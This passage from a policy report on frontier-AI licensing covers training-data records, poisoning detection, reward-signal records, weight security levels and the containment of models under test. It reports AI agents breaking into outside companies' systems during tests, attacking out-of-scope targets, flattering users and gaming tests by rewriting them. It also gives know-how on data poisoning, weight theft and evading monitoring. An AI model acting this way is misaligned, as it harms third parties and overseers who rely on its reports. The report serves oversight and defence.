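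| Synthetic data | Whether used, and from which models | Not a separate item | Whether used | Same records as other self-produced data |

None of the four lists a search of the training data for test questions among its requirements, and none requires a way to prove later that the data has not changed.

### How much can a sample show?

The Chinese sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common problems well, even in a dataset of many millions of documents. If 96% of the sample passes, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset's pass rate is about 95.4% to 96.6%, however large the dataset is. At one minute per item, one person could review the sample in about 67 hours.

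Against tampering, the same sample is almost useless. The largest models in the poisoning study trained on about 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 260 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned:

4,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.004

An assessor would therefore have about a 0.4% chance of drawing even one poisoned document. To have a 95% chance, the assessor would need to draw about 3.1 million documents, and would then have to recognise the poisoned one. The Chinese standard also requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. This is sensible, but an inspector who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could easily miss it.

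### What developers publish now

Most developers publish very little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on its properties, such as size, languages and subjects. Eight companies scored zero on data properties.

| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
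|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, even though journalists have reported many data-licensing deals.

The index measures only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may still keep good records. The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the EU and Californian duties applied, so disclosure may have improved since. IBM shows that a company can publish all of this and stay in business, but its scored model was much smaller than OpenAI's or Google's, and it sells mainly to other businesses.

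Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. A company that publishes a detailed list of its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence against it.

### Trade secrets and scale

Developers also have a legitimate commercial objection to publishing a full record. The choice of sources, their proportions and the design of the filters can all affect a model's quality and can be expensive to work out. IBM told the index that data processing accounted for about $4 million of the $10 million it spent on one model. A rival could use a full public record to avoid much of that work. Attackers could also use it to learn which websites to poison and what the filters miss.

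Confidential filing deals with most of this. The regulator would still need to protect the files, because a single archive of every developer's methods would be very attractive to thieves. It could reduce the risk of theft by leaving the detailed records with each developer and inspecting them there. The FRONTIER Act's assessors, who would have access to unredacted records, could work this way.

But confidential records don't help an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book. The 2024 Chinese document suggests a useful compromise in which developers answer outsiders' questions about how they use data. The author could then ask about her own work without seeing the rest of the list. She would have to trust the answer unless an assessor occasionally checked some of the developer's answers.

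Even at frontier scale, a developer could keep a record of every training document. It can give each one a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The model in the earlier compute example trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens, or 40 billion documents of 1,000 tokens. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints would take up 1.28 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Working out who owns the copyright in 40 billion documents is much harder, and no developer could do it by hand. A law could reasonably require automatic records for everything and legal checks only for large sources and samples.

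### An entry that somebody could check

An entry that reads "publicly available web data, 2026" may be true, but an assessor could do nothing with it. The invented entry below contains enough detail to test:

| Field | Entry | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 12,400,000 pages from 3,100 domains, collected by the developer's own crawler | Compare the crawler's logs with a sample of pages |
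| Dates | 3 to 19 March 2026 | Compare pages with public web archives |
| Terms | Saved crawling rules for every domain; skipped 212 other domains that refused | Search the data for those 212 domains |
| Hazard filter | Biology filter, version 4.2; removed 868,000 pages (7%) | Rerun the filter and read samples of removed and kept pages |
| Test questions | Removed 96 pages that shared at least 13 consecutive words with any of 41 tests | Repeat the search, adding the regulator's secret tests |
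| Personal data | Software deleted email addresses and phone numbers | Search for any that remain |
| Synthetic data | None knowingly included | Read a sample, which may miss well-written AI text |
| Changes | 2 April: deleted 1,204 pages after a publisher complained; 11,530,700 remain | Add up the page counts |
| Fingerprint | Code for the final file, sent to the regulator on 6 April | Recalculate the code |
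| Use | Pre-training, one pass, starting on 9 April | Repeat part of the training |

The developer has to send the fingerprint before training starts. Otherwise it could train on one version of the data and later show the assessor a cleaner one. The assessor should also run the search for secret test questions itself. A search for matching words would still miss paraphrased or translated questions.

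### What nobody can yet verify

Even this entry would prove only that a file existed on 6 April. The developer might have trained on something else, or on that file plus another it never recorded. No known method can recover a complete list of training documents from a model's weights. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it was very probably trained on that passage, but a model that can't reproduce it may have been trained on it too.

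An assessor could test part of the record by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains. The assessor would start from one copy, feed in the recorded data in the recorded order, and check whether the result matched the next copy. Researchers can already resume training from a saved copy when they have the right materials. Souly and colleagues did so with Pythia, an open model, from its halfway point, using the code, saved copies and other settings its creators had published.

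Doing this for a frontier model would be affordable. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the check would need about 694,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million. The other 99% would remain unchecked, so 250 documents could easily go unnoticed there. The repeated portion also may not match the original exactly, because of small numerical differences between runs, so the assessor would have to decide how much difference is suspicious.

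Newer training methods make it harder to define what the record should cover. In reinforcement learning, much of the data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, which do not exist until training is under way. The developer would have to record those attempts as well as the tasks and the scoring programs. Synthetic data can leave a gap in the record, because a developer can train on text from another company's model without ever having seen that model's training data. A developer could carefully remove dangerous biology from the web pages it trains on, then put some of it back by training on such text.

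Privacy law can also conflict with keeping a complete record. If a developer deletes someone's personal data at that person's request, an assessor can no longer read the original document, and a fingerprint of it does not reveal what it contained. For human feedback, a complete file of the rated answers would show which ones people preferred, but the assessor would also need the raters' instructions to know what the developer had asked them to reward.

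## Why would a regulator want the instructions given to human labellers?

Suppose a developer's file of rated answers shows that labellers consistently marked down answers that disagreed with the user. The labellers may have been careless, or they may have followed the developer's instructions. The model learns from the ratings in either case, so an assessor needs the labelling instructions to find out which happened.

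### How an instruction becomes a behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, called a reward model, learned from the rankings to score answers. Its scores guided the main model's training on about 31,000 more prompts.

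The reward model learns scores that predict the labellers' choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then:

chance that a labeller prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

Imagine a user who wants to leave her job to sell paintings and asks what the model thinks of her business plan. Answer A praises her courage and lists some first steps. Answer B points out that the plan depends on selling 40 paintings a month, and that she sold three last year. One developer tells labellers to prefer the answer that best supports what the user is trying to do. Another tells them to prefer the answer that gives her the most accurate picture. Both instructions sound reasonable, but they could easily produce opposite rankings:

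| Instruction | Labellers who prefer A | A's lead in score | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the user's aim | 73% | +1 | 88% |
| Give the most accurate picture | 27% | −1 | 12% |

The last column assumes that the model originally gave each answer half the time. It also includes a penalty that OpenAI used to keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of answer A by e^(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its share from 50% to 88%. Training has therefore exaggerated the labellers' preference, and a weaker penalty would exaggerate it further.

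Training with human labellers can change a model a great deal with little computation. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

### InstructGPT's instructions

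OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Under the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, labellers are to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. They may still favour a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

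Those instructions were for the final evaluation. For labelling the training data, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first, because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. The finished models usually did what users asked even if it could cause harm, and they produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it. An assessor who saw only the evaluation instructions would have got the training priorities backwards.

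The instructions also changed during the project, and researchers settled difficult cases by answering labellers' questions in a shared chat room. A useful record would therefore include every version, with dates, and the answers from the chat room.

Some of InstructGPT's faults may come from particular instructions given to its labellers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the instruction, so their work does not show how strongly the wording affects the model's behaviour. They call for more study of how different instructions affect a model.

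Even with detailed instructions, labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person to save money, so the file would not show where other labellers would have disagreed. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. An assessor would want to know who they were as well as what instructions OpenAI had given them.

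### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

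The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weighting can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer one point higher, while users' ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If the ratings have a weight of 10% and the main signal 90%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. If the ratings' weight rises to 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

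A regulator who had asked only for labelling instructions would have found nothing wrong, because nobody instructs users how to press a thumbs-up button. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, would also have been misleading, because it explicitly discouraged flattery. An assessor with the list of reward signals could have noticed the new thumbs-up signal and asked for a test of flattery, which OpenAI's release process did not include.

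The assessor might still have missed it. OpenAI had the whole record and released the update anyway, because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and an outsider with the record would have had more reason to take them seriously, though not proof that they were right.

### What China and the EU require

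China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of their work (Article 8). Companies must also explain the rules to inspectors on request (Article 19).

The details are in *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), a recommended standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CSET's translation of the related standard on generative AI services, companies may use the two standards together for labelling matters, and the services standard supports China's filing procedure.

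Under GB/T 45674-2025, the organisation in charge of labelling writes one set of rules for teaching a model to do tasks and another for teaching it to respond safely. Both must cover the aims, data format, method, quality measures and how to recognise mistakes. The safety rules also need sample answers to risky prompts. Labellers must pass an exam before they start, and nobody may review their own work. When somebody corrects a label, the organisation must keep the old and new versions, the names of both people and the times. It must discard any batch in which more than 5% of the safety labels fail the safety check.

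An assessor checks the rules against ten points, and rules that miss any of them fail. Most points concern whether the rules cover a subject, so rules that favoured agreeable answers could still pass. The standard defines preference labelling as work done by labellers, which probably leaves out users who press a thumbs-up button.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft, shows how much even the examples given to labellers can matter. For a question about visiting Beijing, the draft's good answer was a long, glowing description and its bad answer was two accurate sentences recommending the city. A reward model trained on such pairs might simply learn to prefer long answers. In the final version, the bad answer recommends Nanjing instead, so labellers can see what is wrong with it, although it is still much shorter than the good one. The recommended share of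 safety labels also fell, from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final version.

In the EU, Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to describe labelling procedures. A general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system. Its developer has to follow Annex XI, which doesn't mention labelling but requires the developer to state what the model is designed to optimise for. The AI Office could reasonably read that as covering the reward signals, though a developer could try to comply with a general statement that the model is designed to be helpful and safe.

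### What developers disclose

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues asked what instructions each company gave for its five largest sources of new human-made data. A second question covered how the company paid the workers, where they lived and what protections they had.

Both questions are among the 12 on acquiring data. The group also covers web crawling and licences, so most companies' scores are only a rough guide to how much they disclose about labelling. However, IBM got a perfect score, so it satisfied both questions, while xAI scored zero and satisfied neither. OpenAI earned one point out of 12, so it missed at least one of the two.

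The index's first edition, in 2023, found all ten companies opaque about data labour. In 2024, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Those companies would have nothing to disclose under a law that required only the instructions given to human labellers, even if another AI model had written or graded their data.

### A record for feedback that no longer comes only from people

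According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, by 2025 the company was training models on sample answers from "humans or existing models". Its reward signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec, and whether users liked it.

When an AI model grades the answers, its prompt serves as the labelling instructions. The choice of grader also matters, because two models given the same prompt can grade differently. In an automated training environment, the model being trained attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and software scores the result. The scoring software determines what the model learns. If it checks only that the program passes its tests, the model can get full marks by rewriting the tests.

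An equivalent record today would therefore cover every source of reward:

| Source of feedback | What the developer would keep | What an assessor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | All versions of the instructions, answers to questions, agreement rates, who the labellers were | Priorities that differ from the published ones |
| Users' ratings | Whose ratings counted and how they became scores | Rewards for flattery |
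| AI graders | The model and version, its full prompt, how often it agrees with people | A bias towards long or confident answers |
| Behaviour specification | All versions, and the rewards and tests that apply each part | Parts that nothing in training supports |
| Automated environments | Tasks, tools, scoring programs, samples of high-scoring attempts | Rewards for cheating |
| The combination | The weight of each signal, with the date and reason for every change | A new signal that overwhelms an older one |

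Such a record could help explain the results of dangerous-behaviour tests. For example, after UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source projects when it was stuck, an assessor could have used the record to check whether the model's training environments ever rewarded stopping and reporting failure.

Most of these documents are short enough to read, unlike the billions of pages in a pre-training dataset. The training environments are too long to read in full, so an assessor would probably have to concentrate on those that supplied the most training.

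### Secrecy and gaming

Developers can fairly object that this record contains some of their most valuable work. A rival that obtained a good grading prompt could start using it the same day. Instructions for safety labelling may also include dangerous requests and examples of what the model should refuse. GB/T 45674-2025 recommends storing safety-labelling data separately from other data.

Confidential filing would protect most of this, just as it would protect records of collected data. Some of the record can safely be public, since OpenAI has published InstructGPT's evaluation instructions and its Model Spec. A regulator could ask developers to publish their general priorities and keep the prompts, weights and worked examples confidential.

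Publishing the exact rules could make them easier to get around. A user who knows exactly what the model will refuse can word a request to fall just within the rules. Attackers can work out much of this anyway by trying thousands of requests, so secrecy only slows them down. Publication also helps outsiders tell faults from deliberate choices. In the GPT-4o case, they could tell that the flattery was a fault because the Model Spec was public.

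Developers could evade the rules too, by filing bland instructions and giving labellers the real ones in a chat room. An assessor could test for this by giving the filed instructions to new labellers and asking them to judge 1,000 pairs from the training record. A sample of that size would measure agreement to within about three percentage points. If the original labellers had agreed with one another 73% of the time but the new ones agreed with them only 55% of the time, the developer would need to explain the gap, though poor training of the new labellers could also cause it. The check is easier for an AI grader, because the assessor can run the same model with the filed prompt and compare the scores.

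A regulator with access to the instructions could also try to control what models say. CSET notes that the Chinese draft counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. A licensing law could let the regulator examine instructions only for their effect on catastrophic risks, and forbid it to dictate answers on political subjects. Officials could still apply pressure informally, and a company waiting for permission to release its next model might change an instruction if one of them called to ask.

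## How well would a developer have to secure its models?

Thieves as well as regulators would want a developer's data records and grading prompts. The model weights are worth more than either, because they contain the result of the developer's work and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. A licence could therefore require a developer to protect its systems from attackers. It could also require the developer to contain its own models, because in 2026 several models broke into outside companies' computers during testing.

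### Five levels of security

The scale most relevant to the first duty runs from SL1 to SL5 and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), who drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. A system's level depends on the strongest attacker it can probably stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues note that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

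| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates | Not set |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights only on servers, records of all copies, outside security reviews | Not set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
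| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how important the operation is to the attacker. SL4 is meant to stop groups that can each run more than 100 such operations a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful that a leading state considers most important. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A licence that required only SL2 would leave the weights exposed to an engineer who had taken a bribe.

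The upper levels need several layers of defence because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody has reported. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and success against one layer does not help with the next. Two layers would let the attacker through 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. But if one administrator's password opens all eight, the developer in effect has only one layer. So an inspector would have to check what the layers have in common as well as count them.

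### How the main measures work

A developer first has to know how many copies of the weights exist. Researchers may have made one for an experiment and forgotten about it, and an attacker needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. A regulator also should not average a developer's security scores, because excellent encryption does not make up for an unlocked server room.

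The developer can then reduce the number of people who can read the weights. Most staff only need to use the model, so they can work through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers but does not let them copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would make this dispute less important, because fewer people would need direct access. Emergency access also needs attention, because experts told RAND that even in well-defended organisations, certain people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access that bypasses many of the defences.

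Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine could copy them then. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by having the chip decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine's software cannot read. Before receiving the key, the chip proves to the developer which program is running there. RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 did not consider it ready for production use.

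Weights are large files, so a developer can also make theft slow by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits a second, it leaves in less than a day:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

At 1 megabit a second, it takes three months:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. Each side may be right about a different kind of system. If a user receives 30 tokens a second and each token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit a second is enough for about 1,000 users at once, so a research team would hardly notice the limit. A public service with a million users at once would need about 1 gigabit a second, and an attacker could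 steal a terabyte at that speed in a little over two hours. The developer could divide the service into 1,000 groups of servers, each limited to 1 megabit a second. The theft would then again take 93 days, unless the attacker got into many of the groups.

An attacker can also make the file smaller. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes most models somewhat worse, but it would cut the 93 days to 23. A limit on outgoing data also does little without good monitoring, because a slow theft can still succeed if nobody notices it, and RAND says that most advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

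None of this stops an employee from walking out with a disk, so SL3 also requires frequent searches of the premises and a programme for detecting insider threats. SL4 adds a ban on unauthorised devices, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.

### What the scale leaves open

A legislature could not simply copy RAND's lists into law. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. For SL4 and SL5, some thought that SL3's measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A regulator could defend requiring SL3 much more easily than requiring SL5.

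In mid-2024, RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5. No combination of existing products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and RAND thought that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. One is a device that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, like the special hardware banks already use to hold secret keys. Another is a set of isolated networks on which researchers could train and study models.

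The scale also covers only the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the methods and know-how that developers use to build better models. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of improvements could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computation, although it would still need many chips.

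Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is in documents, code and people's heads, and a researcher can give it away in a conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could get it. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it, and reaching their two highest security levels might require government help. A law that covered only weights would leave know-how unprotected, but extending it to know-how would mean regulating what researchers say to each other.

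### What laws and developers promise now

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large frontier developer's published safety framework would have to describe its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The bill does not name a security level, so a developer could promise only SL1, meet it and pass its yearly audit. The Under Secretary of Commerce could prevent this by setting a minimum above SL1 in the regulations that the bill requires within 180 days.

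The clause would apply only to "large" frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers would have to report the theft of their weights but would not have to publish a plan to prevent it. Large developers could redact their published plans, because full details would help attackers, and send the complete versions to the Under Secretary. Those versions, like confidential training-data records, would need strong protection against theft.

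California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework cites that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of states' increasingly similar approach. The EU Code of Practice is more specific about attackers. Developers that sign it must say whom their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, who are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

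At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by August 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies cover information security, among other subjects, but they are difficult to compare because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on different security standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tries to document a common approach in *Foundational Security Practices*, but it relies on information from its own members.

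A policy shows what a developer intends, which may differ from what it has done. RAND concluded in 2024 that frontier developers had not fully implemented a list of urgent measures, including insider-threat programmes and tighter limits on access to weights. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which are the easiest to meet. A regulator would need to inspect a developer and pay skilled attackers to test it before accepting that it had reached SL3.

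### Keeping models in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models breached outside companies during tests. UK AISI discovered the same kind of failure in its own tests that July, so moving all dangerous tests to a government laboratory would not be enough to prevent another.

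Good protection against thieves does not remove this risk. RAND's scale deals with attempts to steal, copy or imitate the weights, but a model can attack somebody else's computer while its weights stay where they are. A limit on outgoing data would barely slow such an attack, because the commands for a break-in may take up only a few thousand bytes, which would take a fraction of a second to send even at 1 megabit a second.

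A containment rule would have to start with network access, because every model that broke into an outside company had some route to that company's computers. The safest test environment has no connection to the internet. Testers can copy in the software and web pages that the model needs, or simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks. But models may recognise a simulation and behave differently, so isolation can make the results less reliable.

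If a test needs a live connection, the developer could allow only a short list of addresses. Even a listed site can be a way out if the model can post to it. A model allowed to download open-source software, for example, could try to upload malicious code to the same site, so the connection should be read-only wherever possible. Before the test starts, staff should try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the environment. This takes very little time and would reveal a connection left on by mistake. RAND proposes a similar exercise at SL4, in which the developer repeatedly tries to steal its own weights.

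Clear instructions reduce the danger but cannot replace a barrier. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra still attacked out-of-scope targets in a few runs after the researchers had clarified which targets those were. Even a few such attacks would be too many if the targets were real.

The developer also needs to notice quickly when a barrier fails. Some cyber tests run for more than a day, so staff will be asleep for part of them. Software would have to detect connections to unexpected addresses, cut them off at once and alert a person. It would also have to keep its logs where the model could not alter them. RAND already calls for automatic detection of unusual activity and continuing human checks at SL3, and for hardware protection of the logs at SL4.

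Developers can apply many of their precautions against insiders to AI agents, because an agent inside a company's network resembles an employee with exceptional hacking skills. The agent should have short-lived passwords and access only to the files its task requires, and a person should approve any action involving the model's weights. These precautions also matter outside formal tests, since developers increasingly use agents for ordinary work.

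### Reporting incidents

Reports of such failures could help other developers avoid them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

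The bill does not clearly cover a break-in during a test. If the damage were too small to count as catastrophic and the model had not deceived its developer, the developer would probably have to report the break-in only if it amounted to a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. A developer could argue that it never lost control because it ended the test as soon as it noticed the problem.

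This clause has two other weaknesses. The 72 hours begin only when the developer learns what happened, so poor monitoring would postpone the deadline. The clause would also require the developer to report to the government but not to warn the company whose system its model attacked. That company could use the bill's reporting channel for the public, but only if it discovered the attack itself. A licence could correct both weaknesses by setting a minimum standard of monitoring and requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's system to both the victim and the regulator. It could also ask for regular summaries of failed attempts, because a near escape may reveal the same fault as a successful one.

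### What makes companies comply

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and on a study of seven American security schemes in fields such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. It concludes that an effective scheme has clear security requirements, checks on compliance, means of enforcement, and an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise to run it.

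Examples from other industries show that standards can fail when one part of the system is weak. The American electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and Congress authorized penalties in 2005. Officials responsible for chemical plant security did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. The office that enforces health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. In the payment-card scheme, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

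The authors then outline three possible schemes for AI, and a fourth approach that relies on companies to regulate themselves:

| Approach | Who has to comply | Checks | Penalties | Security, as the authors rate it | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, government penetration tests, incident reports | Fines, suspension, publicity | High | Heavy |
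| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that choose to join | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No common system | None | Low | Light |

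These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' security to determine which existing scheme protects best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

The first approach is the closest to a licence. Developers of more powerful models would submit a security plan for the regulator to approve, and the regulator could stop training or deployment after repeated or severe violations. However, the proposal does not explicitly require developers to wait for approval before training, whereas a licence would.

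Their illustrative figures show how hard it is to match the rules to the danger. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to show that they can resist sophisticated state attackers, which the authors equate with SL3 and SL4. But SL4 does not cover the highest-priority attacks by the most capable states, so a developer could comply fully and still lose its weights to one of them. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations would also have to meet basic controls, for which the authors suggest SL3 as a guide. That seems excessive for small models that spies would have no reason to steal.

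The proposed fines have a similar problem. Fines for a critical violation would start at $10 million and could increase by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2% of yearly revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue would reach its $20 million limit after two days. For a company without revenue, the limit would be zero, so the regulator would have to rely on suspension.

The federal authorisation scheme would burden industry less, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. The scheme would also have to cover the systems developers use to build their models. Federal agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, even though the developers do not have to apply all the same controls to their own development systems.

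Self-regulation alone would improve security the least, but the government help that comes with it would be valuable under any scheme. The government has intelligence about state attackers, teams that can imitate them, and programmes for vetting staff, and a company can't easily get equivalents elsewhere. If a licence required SL4 or SL5, the law should probably entitle developers to this help, because they might be unable to comply without it.

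### Cost and delay

The burden on a developer rises steeply between levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to be little burden at the first two levels and a substantial but manageable one for an ordinary company at the third. The top two could involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Protecting weights should disrupt daily work less, since a developer can keep them in one place, but it would still be inconvenient. At SL5, for example, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even if that meant customers waited longer for the service to return.

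Strict rules might also help foreign rivals, such as the developers in China that Mitch and colleagues mention, which may not face similar requirements. But a theft would help those rivals too. Suppose strict security delays an American developer by two months, and a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead. If only the lead matters, the security is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 percentage points. Whether it could do so depends on how likely a theft would be without it. RAND warns that known cases understate the danger, because many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

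A developer may need years to build an isolated data centre, but only months to train a model that should be kept in one. The regulator would therefore have to set the security level before training, based on a forecast of the model's abilities. If the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer could not reach SL4 in time, but it could delete spare copies and withdraw most people's access within days. A licence could require developers to prepare for this.

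### Published weights

A duty to protect weights conflicts with the practice of publishing them. RAND points out that once a developer has made a model public, securing its own copies has no value. The FRONTIER Act accordingly protects only nonpublic weights. A developer that broke its own security plan could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, yet it could lawfully publish the same weights if it also published the required report. A regulator that considers a model too dangerous for a criminal to steal has the same reason to object when the developer publishes it.

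Developers that plan to publish their models' weights would still need some security before release. An intruder who secretly altered the weights could affect everyone who later downloaded them. Also, nobody knows whether a model is safe to publish until the tests are complete. The containment rules would apply to these developers in full, because a model under test can break into another company's computers whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights.

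## Who would write the standards and check that they are met?

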